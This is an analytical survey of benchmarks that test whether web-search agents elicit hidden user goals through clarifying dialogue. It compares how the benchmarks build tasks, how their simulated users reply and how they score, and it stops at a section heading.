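# Benchmarks for agents that must find out what a user wants through dialogue: what they measure and what they miss

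## Why a complete question cannot test whether an agent understands its user

A search agent is a language model that searches and reads web pages over many steps before it answers. Researchers compare search agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of these benchmarks give the agent a complete question at the start. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks whose tasks start with an underspecified request, one that leaves out information needed to tell which answer the user wants. The agent has to get the missing information by talking with the user, who is played by a second language model.

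In *VibeSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark by Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and UniPat AI, one user opens by asking for "some good new games to buy and play". The user, a 29-year-old freelance graphic designer who also posts videos about game art, has much narrower requirements. The games must have been released in 2025 and reached Platinum or Gold on Steam's Best of 2025 list. They must sell for a single price with no in-app purchases, run on an engine licensed from another company, and come from a studio with its own art department. That department must have won or been nominated for a DICE Award, a games-industry prize, before 2025. The agent is not shown this full set of requirements, which is the task's hidden goal. The user reveals some of them as the agent delivers partial results, but reveals the two about the art department only if the agent asks about such things.

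A single-turn benchmark would have put the whole list into the prompt. BrowseComp, for example, consists of 1,266 questions that people wrote to be hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). In that style, the designer's request would be roughly "Which 2025 games with a Platinum or Gold place on Steam's list, no in-app purchases and a licensed engine come from a studio whose own art team had DICE recognition before 2025?" The search would still be hard, because the agent would have to cross-check a sales list, a set of engines and old award records, but it would not have to find out what the designer means by "good". Benchmarks that ask for longer outputs often specify even more in the prompt. WideSearch, which asks for tables, gives the table's layout, and Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, found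 requests of up to about 800 tokens (word fragments) in DeepResearch Bench, a collection of report-writing tasks.

An agent that never asks anything loses nothing on questions like these. Asking would only waste a turn.

Shortening the question while keeping a single answer key does not solve the problem either. Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) show why in *FinInteract*, which uses questions about company filings. For 2023, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" can be defensibly answered with $46.75 billion for the whole company or $62.87 billion for the segment that holds its apps. For each of 173 questions, they recorded both the reading the user intends and the default reading a non-expert would assume, then graded the same outputs against both. GPT-4o, with search but no way to ask, scored 37.0 percent against the default answers and 12.1 percent against the intended ones. A benchmark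 with one key would probably have used the default answers, since annotators who saw only the question and the passage chose the default reading as correct 66 percent of the time. Such a benchmark would have credited GPT-4o with about three times its real success, mostly for guessing the default reading.

Some evidence also suggests that progress on complete questions does not carry over to ambiguous ones. In *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models from a 15-month period and found that scores rose sevenfold on BrowseComp but barely changed on their own ambiguous questions. This contrast is probably slightly exaggerated, because while building the benchmark they revised any question that at least two of three models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) could answer without asking, which removed lucky guesses by some of the newest models in the comparison. Still,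 those models were free to ask questions during the test, so a model that had become better at asking would have scored higher.

### The loop of searching, reading, asking and answering

InteractComp and VibeSearchBench run their agents with ReAct, a method from 2023 in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. In InteractComp, each round begins with the question, a memory of the earlier rounds and the result of the last action. The model reasons, then searches, asks the user a question, or answers. A search returns the top five Google results. In the standard setting the model has at most ten rounds, and it states its confidence along with its answer. Each round allows only one action, so a round used to ask the user can't be used to search, and the agent has to judge which will narrow down the answer more.

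VibeSearchBench gives the agent a separate tool for reading pages. The agent names one or more pages and what it hopes to learn from them, and the tool returns a summary for that purpose. Other tools search Google Scholar and run Python code. The agent can use all of these many times before it writes to the user again, and it can then show partial results as well as ask questions. Both are forms of elicitation, which means getting the user to reveal the hidden goal. VibeSearchBench argues that the two belong together, because people often cannot state a preference until they have seen something to react to. An agent that asks all its questions before searching would miss those preferences.

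Everything the agent reads, including the user's messages, accumulates in its context window, the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. VibeSearchBench sets the limit at 256,000 tokens. Context overflow occurs when the conversation and retrieved text no longer fit. Under ReAct, the model then summarises its own context and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. The summary may leave out a condition that the user mentioned early on. In the last step, synthesis, the agent combines what it found into the final answer, table, graph or report.

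### The five parts of an interactive benchmark

The game buyer's task has the five parts found in every benchmark of this kind: a hidden goal, a simulated user, an agent with its tools, a record of the dialogue and a final score.

The hidden goal is the designer's full list of conditions. The simulated user is a language model that has this list and answers from it under fixed rules. The most important is the disclosure rule, which determines what the simulated user reveals and what the agent must do first. With a loose rule, the user would recite the whole list at the first "anything else?", and the agent would in effect have a complete question again. A very strict rule could make the user reveal nothing even when the agent asks a sensible question.

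The agent consists of the model under test, its search engine, its page reader and its limits on rounds and text. Two models are comparable only if everything except the model is the same. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the most fixed. The model under test only writes the clarifying questions, while a fixed language model uses the replies to rewrite the request and a fixed search agent called WebDancer does all the searching. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model asks clarifying questions, but not how well it would have searched.

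The dialogue record contains every question, reply and search, so it can show why an agent's final answer was wrong. The answer alone doesn't reveal whether the agent never asked, asked about the wrong thing, or ignored a useful reply.

For the final score, a grader compares the agent's output with a reference that fits the hidden goal. The reference may be a single short answer or a set of nuggets, which are small checkable statements that a good answer should contain. In VibeSearchBench it is a graph of triples, where each triple is one fact written as head, relation and tail, such as "Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, business model, buy-to-play". The game buyer's graph has 229 triples. The score is triplet F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the agent's output matches the reference) and recall (how much of the reference the output covers). Some benchmarks add a full-information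 condition, a control run where the agent gets the missing information at the start. Without this control, a low score could just mean that the search was too hard.

### From clarifying questions to search agents

Clarifying questions are much older than agents that browse the web. In a 2004 track at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, participants could submit a form with clarifying questions alongside their results (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020, *MIMICS*).

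Later work usually starts from Qulac, the dataset introduced in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues, 2019). It divides 198 TREC search topics into 762 facets, which are the different things people might want when they type the same query, such as "dinosaur". Crowd workers wrote clarifying questions for the topics and then answered them from the standpoint of each facet, which gave over 10,000 question-answer pairs. One good question, chosen by an oracle, improved the precision of the top search result by over 170 percent. Systems could only choose from the questions already in the dataset, because an offline test would otherwise have needed a human answer to every question a system might invent. The dataset therefore could not test whether a system would think of the right question by itself.

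MIMICS replaced crowd workers with real users. Bing had begun to show a pane with a clarifying question and up to five clickable answers, and Zamani and colleagues released 414,362 queries from September 2019 with their click data. Only 71,188 of the panes drew any clicks. About 95 percent of all the panes carried the same generic line, asking the user to select an option to refine the search. A click shows only that somebody found an option worth trying, so the team added a smaller set with human quality labels.

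For a while, work on question answering had systems list the possible answers instead of asking users what they meant. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, took 14,042 questions from real Google searches, found over half of them ambiguous, and had the system return every plausible answer with a rewritten question for each. Asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, the system should give 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November 2001 for cinemas. The researchers preferred this to prolonging the user's session with questions. This is sensible for questions like theirs, which had 2.1 distinct answers on average, but nobody could list every reading of "good new games". *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) returned to asking the user, with a clarification question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

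*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) moves the problem from questions to tasks for agents. Its benchmark, IN3, includes the instruction "Locate the best yoga class in my city", which leaves out the city and the criteria for "best". Human annotators, with suggestions from GPT-4, marked the missing details and ranked them on three levels of importance, with the city above the criteria. Of the 108 test tasks, 95 are vague. IN3 also lets models write their own questions, and the team had GPT-4 play the user when generating training conversations. Deng and colleagues object that such benchmarks lack search tasks with verifiable answers.

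InteractComp combined the two lines of work in October 2025. Its agents search the open web for short, checkable answers and can question a user along the way. Four more benchmarks followed within ten months. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) present one of them, DiscoBench, in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, partly as a correction of InteractComp. They find InteractComp's yes-or-no replies too unlike real conversation and criticise its focus on ambiguity in the opening question. A DiscoBench question leads through a chain of intermediate steps, up to three of which are ambiguous, so a wrong guess early on spoils the later searches.

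### The five main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Hidden from the agent | User's replies | Score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InteractComp, Deng and colleagues | October 2025 | 210 questions, English and Chinese | Details that separate a little-known answer from a popular one | "Yes", "no" or "I don't know" | Correct short answer | 17: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, Doubao-1.6, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B |
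| IDRBench, Feng and colleagues | January 2026 | 100 report tasks, English and Chinese | Detail cut from a longer request, and the choices made in a matching report | General guidance based on that report | Similarity to the report and coverage of the requested aspects; turns and tokens used | 7: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4.1-Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
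| *VibeSearchBench* | May 2026 | 200 tasks, English and Chinese | Needs that the user states in stages | The next need, once the agent meets a condition | Triplet F1 | 7: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2.6, Seed2.0 Pro |
| DiscoBench, Tao and colleagues | June 2026 | 211 questions, mainly Chinese | Facts that settle one to three ambiguous steps | A prepared clue | Correct final answer and intermediate steps; detection of ambiguity; quality of questions; cost | 11: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Max, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, Hunyuan-3.0 |
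| Clarify-Then-Search, Huang and colleagues | August 2026 | 518 queries from Baidu search data | Constraints cut from the full query, such as time or region | A minimal answer, or "unknown" | Weighted share of nuggets recovered | 7: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ERNIE-4.5-Turbo, Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 |

Scores from different rows use different scales. A 30 on VibeSearchBench is an F1 score over a few hundred facts, while a 30 on InteractComp would mean 63 correct answers out of 210.

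### Which models the scores describe

A benchmark can be much newer than the models it tests. Clarify-Then-Search came out in August 2026 but tested models from 2025, and the newest OpenAI model in the 2026 conference version of InteractComp is still GPT-5. Feng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro because the Gemini 3 Pro models ran unreliably in their workflow. DiscoBench and VibeSearchBench test the most recent models, but developers have released newer ones since. None of the five sets of scores shows what the strongest models of December 2026 can do.

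Wang and colleagues adapted InteractComp's design to financial filings and tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3. No model scored above 44 percent when it had to find out the intended reading for itself, and for eleven models, being able to ask brought no gain over search alone. Five models, mostly older or smaller ones, also ran with full information and scored between 90 and 95 percent. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where agents use software tools for a simulated user, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a recall of 61.8 percent for questions on underspecified tasks and GPT-5.5 reached 51.0 percent, each in its better setup. In *iPrefBench* (2026), agents operating a phone phrased their questions well once they decided to ask, but often failed to notice that they needed to ask.

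These tests suggest that the weakness persists in models newer than those of 2025, but none of them uses the open web, so they do not measure how large it is in search agents. A newer model's general strength is not a safe basis for estimating it either. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests agents on shopping and customer-service tasks with incomplete and changing goals. When the models used a better questioning strategy, their ranking changed. Qwen3.7-max then came first on the shopping tasks and GPT-5.5 on the customer-service tasks, and neither ranking could be inferred from the results without questions.

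## How a hidden goal is built into a task

The five benchmarks create a hidden goal and an underspecified request in three ways. InteractComp and DiscoBench start from a known answer and withhold the facts that single it out. Clarify-Then-Search and IDRBench start from a complete request and cut it down. VibeSearchBench's annotators write the vague request first and work out the details afterwards. The choice limits how much a task can hide and affects how closely the task resembles what people really ask for.

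### Withholding what tells two answers apart

InteractComp's annotators, who are master's and doctoral students, look for two similar things of which one is much better known. The obscure one becomes the target, meaning the correct answer. The famous one becomes the distractor, which an agent is likely to give if it doesn't ask. In the example that Deng and colleagues work through, the target is Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, and the distractor is baseball. The annotators follow a short algorithm:

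1. List the attributes of the target, F(A), and of the distractor, F(B).
2. Write the question only from attributes that both share, F(A) ∩ F(B). In both sports two sides alternate between attack and defence, and players take turns hitting a projectile that can fly at over 100 miles an hour while the other side tries to stop it in the air.
3. Put attributes that only the target has into a hidden context. Hornussen players lash a plastic puck with a long wooden rod, and 18 to 20 defenders block it with wooden boards on a fan-shaped field about 300 metres long.
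4. Rewrite the question if four or more things fit it, or if its text alone gives the answer away.
5. Rewrite the context if question and context together still allow a second answer.

At least two annotators also paraphrase each question and check that the same candidates still fit, so that the ambiguity comes from missing facts rather than clumsy wording.

The simulated user answers from the hidden context, so an agent could rule out baseball by asking whether the players hit a puck, but that would not be enough to identify Hornussen. In one failed run, the agent asked four questions and ran three searches, all about hockey-like features, and then answered "ice hockey". A benchmark question can evidently lead to wrong answers that its writer didn't plan.

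DiscoBench's questions are longer chains. A language model expands hand-picked topics into simple factual questions and links them, and annotators check and rebuild the result. Tao and colleagues call each step of the chain a checkpoint. They look for checkpoints where loosening a constraint lets several candidates fit, and use only those where the rest of the chain still works and a single clue from the user restores the intended answer. Of the 211 questions, 44 have one such ambiguity, 82 have two and 85 have three, for a total of 463. The ambiguities come in four types.

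| Type | Number | Original detail | What replaces it | The user's clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: several things fit | 176 | A game by the studio Pathea Games that won the bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards | A game by the studio that "won an award", which fits two games | The name of the prize |
| Factual error: the description is false | 125 | The "Land of Windmills", for the Netherlands | The "Land of Hajimi", an invented name | The user misremembered and meant windmills |
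| Version: the answer depends on the date or edition | 109 | A footballer's substitution in the 60th minute of a 2018 match | A substitution in March or April, which fits two matches | The exact date |
| Criteria: the answer depends on the standard or ranking | 53 | A city on a list of top beer festivals, nicknamed the "Ice City" | The same without the nickname, which fits Munich on a world list and Harbin on a Chinese one | The nickname |

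In the Pathea question, one ambiguity can lead to another. The agent has to find the prize-winning game, then the publisher of that game's predecessor, then a prize-winning game from that publisher, and finally a date in that second game's history. Two Pathea games have won awards, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and so have three of the publisher's games. An agent that picks *Portia* can still find a publisher for the next step, and its search results may not reveal the mistake.

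### Cutting down a finished request

Huang and colleagues start from queries that people typed into Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They merge and clean these up into 518 "intent queries", each of which states a full need, and then make each one vague by removing some of its constraints. For example, they shorten "best universities for AI in Europe for master's study" to "best universities for AI".

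The intent query is the whole hidden goal. A simulated user with this query can reveal an interest in master's study in Europe, but cannot answer questions about tuition fees or teaching language, although most real applicants could. The models often asked first about details missing from the query. When they were allowed one question, the simulated user answered "unknown" between 60 and 70 percent of the time. Some of those questions were surely poor, but a one-line goal also contains few details for a good question to uncover.

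IDRBench uses longer texts, 100 research requests from DeepResearch Bench, each with a finished report. Feng and colleagues had a language model shorten the requests by 10 to 90 percent while keeping the topic and main purpose. One original is a request for the characters of *Saint Seiya*, a Japanese comic and cartoon series, grouped by class of armour, with every significant character's power level, signature techniques, key appearances and fate. The short version is a request for an overview of the major armour classes and their representative characters. Another original is a request for study notes on the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist text, that apply to a list of parts of life, including careers, marriage and parenting. The short version replaces the list with "various aspects of life".

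Each shortened request keeps its original report as the target, so the hidden goal includes both the details cut from the request and the report writer's choices about what to cover and stress. Because the simulated user answers from the report, an agent can learn about preferences that even the full request never mentioned. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the report is only one reasonable outcome. An agent could write an equally good *Saint Seiya* overview with different emphases and still score lower.

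### Starting from a vague request

For *VibeSearchBench*, an expert in one of 20 domains invents a search scenario and a vague opening query. The expert then acts out a conversation with an AI assistant, gradually adding requirements, and builds a graph of the facts that the user should end up with. From the conversation and the graph, the team synthesises a persona with a background, the opening query and a sequence of staged needs. Each stage pairs a condition on the agent's behaviour with the need that the user states once the agent meets it. The original expert corrects the persona. Two other experts must then both approve the task, including its facts, the naturalness of the conversation and the order of the needs. More than 60 experts took part, and each accepted task cost about $300.

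One persona is a 24-year-old who has switched from computer science to mathematics and plans a six-part blog series. The user first asks how calculus developed from Newton and Leibniz's intuitive tool into today's rigorous analysis. Over ten more stages, the user asks about the dispute over who invented calculus, then about the Bernoulli brothers, later about theorems named after the wrong person, and finally about who taught whom at which university. Most of these questions arise from something the assistant has just explained. Deleting words from the opening question could not produce this sequence, which resembles ordinary curiosity much more than a query with a missing date does.

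Long scripts are also easy to get wrong. In the fifth stage of the game buyer's script, the user wants to "filter out 3A and 2A games", meaning games with large and medium budgets. But the sixth stage begins once the agent has narrowed the list *to* such games, and the reference graph includes *Kingdom Come: Deliverance II*, labelled as AA. The writer probably meant "filter for". An agent that takes the line literally will reject a correct answer and may not trigger the next stage. The wording passed review and appears in one of the two scripts that the team chose to print in full.

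### Checking that the agent has to ask

If an agent can reach the hidden goal without asking the user, the task measures only how well the agent searches or guesses. InteractComp has the strictest check for this. Its annotators first looked through five pages of Google results by hand to confirm that a search did not answer each question. They then tested the questions on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with five rounds for each model, and revised any question that at least two of the three answered without asking.

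This filter partly explains one of InteractComp's main results. When eight models could search but not ask the user anything, they scored between 6.7 and 9.5 percent, and Deng and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone cannot resolve the ambiguity. But low scores were to be expected, because the team had already rewritten the questions that capable models could answer without the user's help.

The size of this selection effect is unclear. The rule alone does not force scores below 10 percent. If at most one of the three models can answer any given question, their scores add up to at most 100 percent, so they could average as much as 33 percent. In the search-only test, GPT-5 scored 9.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.3 percent, both far below that. But models tend to succeed on the same questions. If all three could answer the same 40 percent of the first drafts, the filter would have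 caught all of those drafts and could have pushed the scores close to zero. The number of revised questions would help distinguish these cases, but Deng and colleagues do not report it. They also do not say whether the models could search during the trials. If the models could not search, the filter mainly removed questions they could answer from memory, and selection explains less of the search-only scores.

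Six of the eight models in the search-only test had no part in the filtering, and they scored between 6.7 and 8.8 percent, so the questions are hard not only for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. There is still a selection effect, because questions that two strong models fail will usually be hard for other models too. The filter is a sensible way to build a test of whether agents ask the user for what they need. But because the 210 questions were chosen for being unanswerable without the user, the search-only scores don't measure how often an agent that only searches would fail on ordinary vague queries.

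DiscoBench's check is more lenient. Tao and colleagues had a model attempt each of 314 candidate questions without asking for clarification, once from memory and once with up to 25 searches and page visits. A correct answer on the second attempt suggests that clarification is unnecessary, but they did not drop a question for that reason alone. They removed 78 candidates. In 49 of these, common sense was enough to spot the planted error. The model could answer another 21 both from memory and by searching, and another three could be solved without asking and had alternatives that were obvious from the text.

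They were lenient because the model saw the whole question in these trials, whereas in the benchmark the user reveals one checkpoint at a time. A later part of a question can resolve an ambiguity in an earlier part, as it does in two of the three examples they print. The Pathea question later describes the prize-winning game as a sequel, which fits *Sandrock* but not *Portia*, the first game in the series. The beer-festival question later mentions a satellite from the same city, which points to Harbin rather than Munich. A person with either question would presumably ask all of it at once, and a careful agent could then settle these points without asking. Some of DiscoBench's ambiguity therefore comes from splitting questions into parts.

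Guessing also works fairly often in DiscoBench. Among ambiguous checkpoints that nine models had all reached, agents passed an average of 56.5 percent when they neither asked a question nor ran more than three searches. That is roughly the rate to expect when only two or three candidates fit and one is the natural first choice.

The other three teams do not describe testing whether each task requires a question. Huang and colleagues chose queries for which they expected clarification to help, and they support this with an average improvement. Searching with the blurred query alone recovered 19.4 percent of the weighted nuggets, and one clarifying question added between 3.1 and 7.0 points, depending on the model. Some constraints may have made no difference to the answer, but these cannot be identified from an average.

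Feng and colleagues checked their shortened requests by hand for consistency, naturalness and safety. A model never strictly needs to ask questions to write an open-ended report, so they compared each model's reports on the same task with and without interaction. Interaction raised the alignment score in 74.4 percent of the 700 pairs and lowered it in 19.9 percent. They did not analyze variation between repeated runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance. They also did not break down the results by how much of the request the model had removed, which would be useful because a request that is only 10 percent shorter may hide nothing that matters.

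VibeSearchBench includes no run in which the agent receives only the opening query. This hardly matters for the game buyer task, since no agent would guess that "good" means an art department with a DICE nomination. It matters more for the history of calculus task. The printed part of that task's graph includes Archimedes' method of exhaustion, Newton's *Method of Fluxions* and Leibniz's notation, all of which a thorough answer to the opening query could mention without further input from the user. Without a run on the opening query alone, nobody can tell how many of the graph's 349 triples depend on the conversation.

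### How much each construction can hide

An InteractComp task hides very little information. The annotators allow at most three candidates per question, and anyone who knew the candidates could choose between them with two yes-or-no questions. The task is difficult because the agent has to think of the obscure candidate, or of an attribute that would lead to it. The hidden context lists half a dozen attributes of Hornussen, but they all identify a single thing. A task built this way cannot represent a user with several separate wishes.

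DiscoBench can represent up to three ambiguities, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, the agent cannot ask which of the publisher's games the user means before it has found the publisher. The evaluation only partly tests this dependence, because the simulated user's instructions mark the run as finished once the agent gives a wrong answer at a checkpoint. The agent then misses the remaining checkpoints, but the benchmark never tests whether it would search for a long time on a false assumption, which Tao and colleagues warn about.

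Clarify-Then-Search represents the user's goal as a handful of mostly unrelated constraints. For example, whether an applicant wants Europe doesn't affect whether they want a master's degree, and the agent can ask about the two in any order. IDRBench can also represent softer wishes about scope and emphasis, which people commissioning a report often care about. But no one has listed these wishes, so it is impossible to count how many a task contains or how many the agent uncovered.

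Only VibeSearchBench represents a long list of wants. Its two printed scripts have 10 and 11 stages, and its reference graphs average 298 triples. However, the game buyer's conditions are all strict filters. A real buyer might accept a game with in-app purchases if it looked wonderful, or drop the award requirement after learning that it left almost nothing to buy. The other four constructions also lack such compromises, and Tao and colleagues leave ambiguity about subjective preferences to future work.

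### Do blurred queries resemble real ones?

A finished query with words removed may be quite different from what a person with a vague need would write. One of IDRBench's shortened requests asks for ways to scale Kubernetes nodes, the machines in a computing cluster, "beyond the standard Cluster Autoscaler". Whoever writes that already knows the field and has rejected the usual tool. The model that shortened the request cut the reason for rejecting the tool, which an expert would probably have included, and kept vocabulary that a beginner would lack. The shortened request also reads as complete. Somebody who asks for an overview of *Saint Seiya* may well want an overview, and an agent that simply writes one has not obviously misunderstood anything.

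InteractComp's questions have a different problem, in that they omit the details people would be most likely to remember. In a summary for general readers, Deng and colleagues give the example of people who describe something they only partly remember. But the 79-word Hornussen question covers league governance and protective gear and omits the puck and the wooden boards. Someone who had once seen the sport would surely remember the boards first. The questions have to omit such striking details because they would give the answer away. DiscoBench's "Land of Hajimi" is no more natural. The clue presents it as a slip of memory, but people who half-remember windmills don't usually invent a word.

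Clarify-Then-Search is the closest to real behaviour because it is built from queries by a search engine's users. But the agent never sees a query as a user typed it. The team merged and normalised the original queries, which may have removed any vagueness in their wording, and then removed constraints of its own choosing. Huang and colleagues write that users in real search logs frequently omit details such as period, region and definitions, but they publish no counts and do not compare their blurred queries with logged ones.

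The other evidence from real queries is indirect. Deng and colleagues cite Search Arena and WildChat, two collections of conversations between people and AI systems, as evidence that real requests are often underspecified, but they did not take their own questions from either. The Google searches used in AmbigQA show that ambiguity is common, but they do not show which answer each person wanted. The Bing clicks in MIMICS show at most one preference.

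A fairer test of realism would use logs of whole conversations. Researchers could record which conditions people added after their opening messages and compare these with the conditions that a benchmark removes. If people mostly leave out their purpose or taste, for instance, a benchmark that deletes dates and regions tests agents on the wrong omissions. None of the five teams reports such a comparison. The comparison would still miss any wishes that people never stated, including those of users who gave up after a poor first answer.

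## What the simulated user reveals, and how far it resembles a person

An agent learns about the hidden goal only from the simulated user's replies, so the rules for what that user reveals determine how much a good question helps. These rules differ widely across the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model playing the user | What that model reads | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| InteractComp | GPT-4o | The hidden context | "Yes", "no" or "I don't know" |
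| DiscoBench | Gemini 3 Flash | A prepared clue for each ambiguous step | The clue, after a suitable question |
| Clarify-Then-Search | ERNIE-4.5-Turbo | The full query and one question at a time | The detail asked for, if the query states it, otherwise "unknown" |
| IDRBench | GPT-5.1 | The request and the finished target report | General guidance towards that report, in under 50 words per answer |
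| *VibeSearchBench* | Seed2.0 Pro | A persona and an ordered list of stages | The next stage, once the agent meets its condition |

### What one question can buy

Deng and colleagues use the strictest rule. GPT-4o replies "yes" only if the hidden context clearly confirms what the agent asked, "no" if the context contradicts it, and "I don't know" otherwise. In the Hornussen task, an agent that asks whether the players hit a puck should get a "yes". An agent that asks whether the sport is Swiss should get an "I don't know", because the context never mentions Switzerland and GPT-4o isn't allowed to use what it knows about the sport. The agent's instructions also forbid it to ask the user to confirm a complete answer, so it can't go through a list of sports by name. The team chose narrow replies so that the agent has to form a hypothesis and cannot treat the user as a second search engine.

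In DiscoBench, one suitable question is usually enough to resolve an ambiguity. For example, if an agent finds two prize-winning Pathea games and asks which one the user means, the simulated user names the prize. Tao and colleagues found that agents that searched and then asked passed an average of 93.4 percent of the ambiguous steps across nine models.

The rule in Clarify-Then-Search falls between these two. An agent that asks the university applicant which region they mean gets "Europe" but learns nothing about the master's degree. The model that rewrites the query can't add the degree either, because it sees only the vague query and the replies. Huang and colleagues separated the two roles so that every detail added to the query must come from a question the agent asked.

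The rules differ most on an open question such as "Is there anything else that matters to you?" In InteractComp, the agent may ask only yes-or-no questions, and the simulated user could not answer this one from any hidden context. In Clarify-Then-Search, the reply would probably be "unknown", because the question names no particular detail. Most people would answer the question, and IDRBench's simulated user would answer it fully, because its prompt includes a warning that leaving out key requirements could harm the report.

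Deng and colleagues measured how much the reply format affects accuracy. They kept InteractComp's questions and hidden contexts but let GPT-4o reply in free-form sentences. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that in the standard setting and the full-information condition.

| Model | Three-way replies | Free-form replies | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.73% | 25.71% | 67.88% |
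| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.74% | 17.14% | 65.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.28% | 11.43% | 69.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.46% | 7.62% | 59.07% |

GPT-5 nearly doubled its score from the standard setting, though the share of its rounds spent on questions fell from 31 to 28 percent, so each reply must have been more useful. Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost nothing. The four models stayed in the same order, but the gap between the first and the last grew from 6 points to 18. How far apart GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 appear therefore depends heavily on which version of the benchmark is used.

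Deng and colleagues argue that if narrow replies were the main obstacle, free-form replies should bring the models close to their full-information scores. GPT-5 stays 42 points below, so they conclude that its main problem is not asking about the right attributes. This is mostly convincing, but the comparison is a little unfair to the free-form setting, because a free-form reply presumably still covers only what the agent asked, while the full context supplies half a dozen attributes at once. Also, 12 of the 26 points GPT-5 scores with free-form replies depend on the reply format, so its standard score of 13.73 percent doesn't measure only how well it asks.

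### The game buyer's script

*VibeSearchBench* has the most elaborate rule. Its game buyer goes through ten stages in a fixed order and reveals at most one per message:

1. The buyer asks for good new games.
2. Once the agent recommends any games, the buyer asks for 2025 releases only.
3. Once the agent has filtered by year, the buyer asks for Platinum and Gold games from Steam's list.
4. Once the agent has that list, the buyer asks for each game's original price and minimum graphics card.
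5. Once the agent has given both for every game, the buyer adds the conditions on budget size and in-app purchases.
6. Once the agent has applied these, the buyer asks who developed each game and with which engine, and rejects engines that a studio built for itself.
7. If the agent asks about the developers' production teams or how they make their art, the buyer asks for studios with their own art department.
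8. If the agent asks about awards or recognition for the art teams, the buyer adds the DICE condition.
9. Once the agent has applied it, the buyer asks for the name of each art department, the award category and the venue of the ceremony.
10. Once the agent has supplied these, the buyer asks for a summary of all the remaining games.

While a condition is unmet, the simulated user comments on the results, asks for more detail or questions whether the list is complete. It must never tell the agent what to ask. If the agent raises a topic that no stage covers, the user replies with something like "doesn't matter". Most stages open only after the agent has finished a piece of research, so a failed search, like a missed question, can keep a need hidden.

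Stage 7 is very hard to reach by sensible questioning. The buyer makes videos about game art, but none of the buyer's earlier scripted lines mentions art. The conversation up to then has covered release dates, a sales list, prices, graphics cards and engines. An attentive assistant might ask about genre, platform or playing with friends, but the simulated user dismisses these questions because the script doesn't cover them. A better question is "Is there anything else you look for in a developer?", which a real buyer with these tastes would answer by mentioning the art department. But it doesn't clearly meet the stage's condition, which requires a question about production teams or art.

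An agent can also ask about art too soon, for example by asking in its first reply whether the buyer cares who made a game's art. The simulated user isn't allowed to skip ahead to stage 7, but it also can't dismiss the question, because it may dismiss only topics that no stage covers. Its instructions don't say how to respond in this case. The persona has the buyer share further criteria "if someone asks me directly about my preferences", but the strict order of the stages prevents this.

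The script on the history of calculus is fairer. Four of its 11 stages open only if the agent asks a particular question, but the questions are easier to guess. Two of them are whether the user wants to know more about the people who spread early calculus and whether the user is curious about the history of particular theorems. An assistant that ends its answers by offering to go deeper has a good chance of asking both.

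In *VibeSearchBench*, the simulated user should send an end signal once the agent has dealt with every stage, but it did so in almost no runs. With ReAct, runs of all seven models ended because the agent gave its final answer or ran out of rounds. The paper attributes the missing signals to inefficient elicitation and concludes that every model left some of the user's needs unaddressed.

Scripts like the game buyer's may also explain some of these runs. Because the order is strict, an agent that never asks about art teams can't get past stage 6, however well it searches. The end signal also depends on the simulated user judging that the agent has covered everything "comprehensively". The same prompt tells this user to keep pushing and to doubt that answers are complete, so it may well find fault with a finished job.

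The agents are probably partly to blame too, because they seem to have rarely explored what else the user might want. Dismissive replies made up between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of the simulated user's messages, depending on the model and on whether the task was professional or from everyday life. At about 14 user messages per run, even the highest rate is roughly one per conversation. Agents that had tried many topics without success would have received more dismissive replies, although one message can dismiss several questions.

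Counts of how many runs reached each stage would help decide between these explanations, but *VibeSearchBench* does not report them. If most game-buying runs stopped at stage 6, the likely cause would be the script, whereas stopping at stage 3 or 4 would suggest a problem with the agent. Another test would be to have people play the assistant. If they never reached the DICE condition either, the benchmark should not penalize models for missing it.

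Missing the last stages may not lower an agent's final score much. In the published excerpt of the game buyer's reference graph, 4 of the 18 triples concern art departments or their awards. If the excerpt is typical, an agent could miss both hidden conditions and still find most of the facts.

### A user who has already read the report

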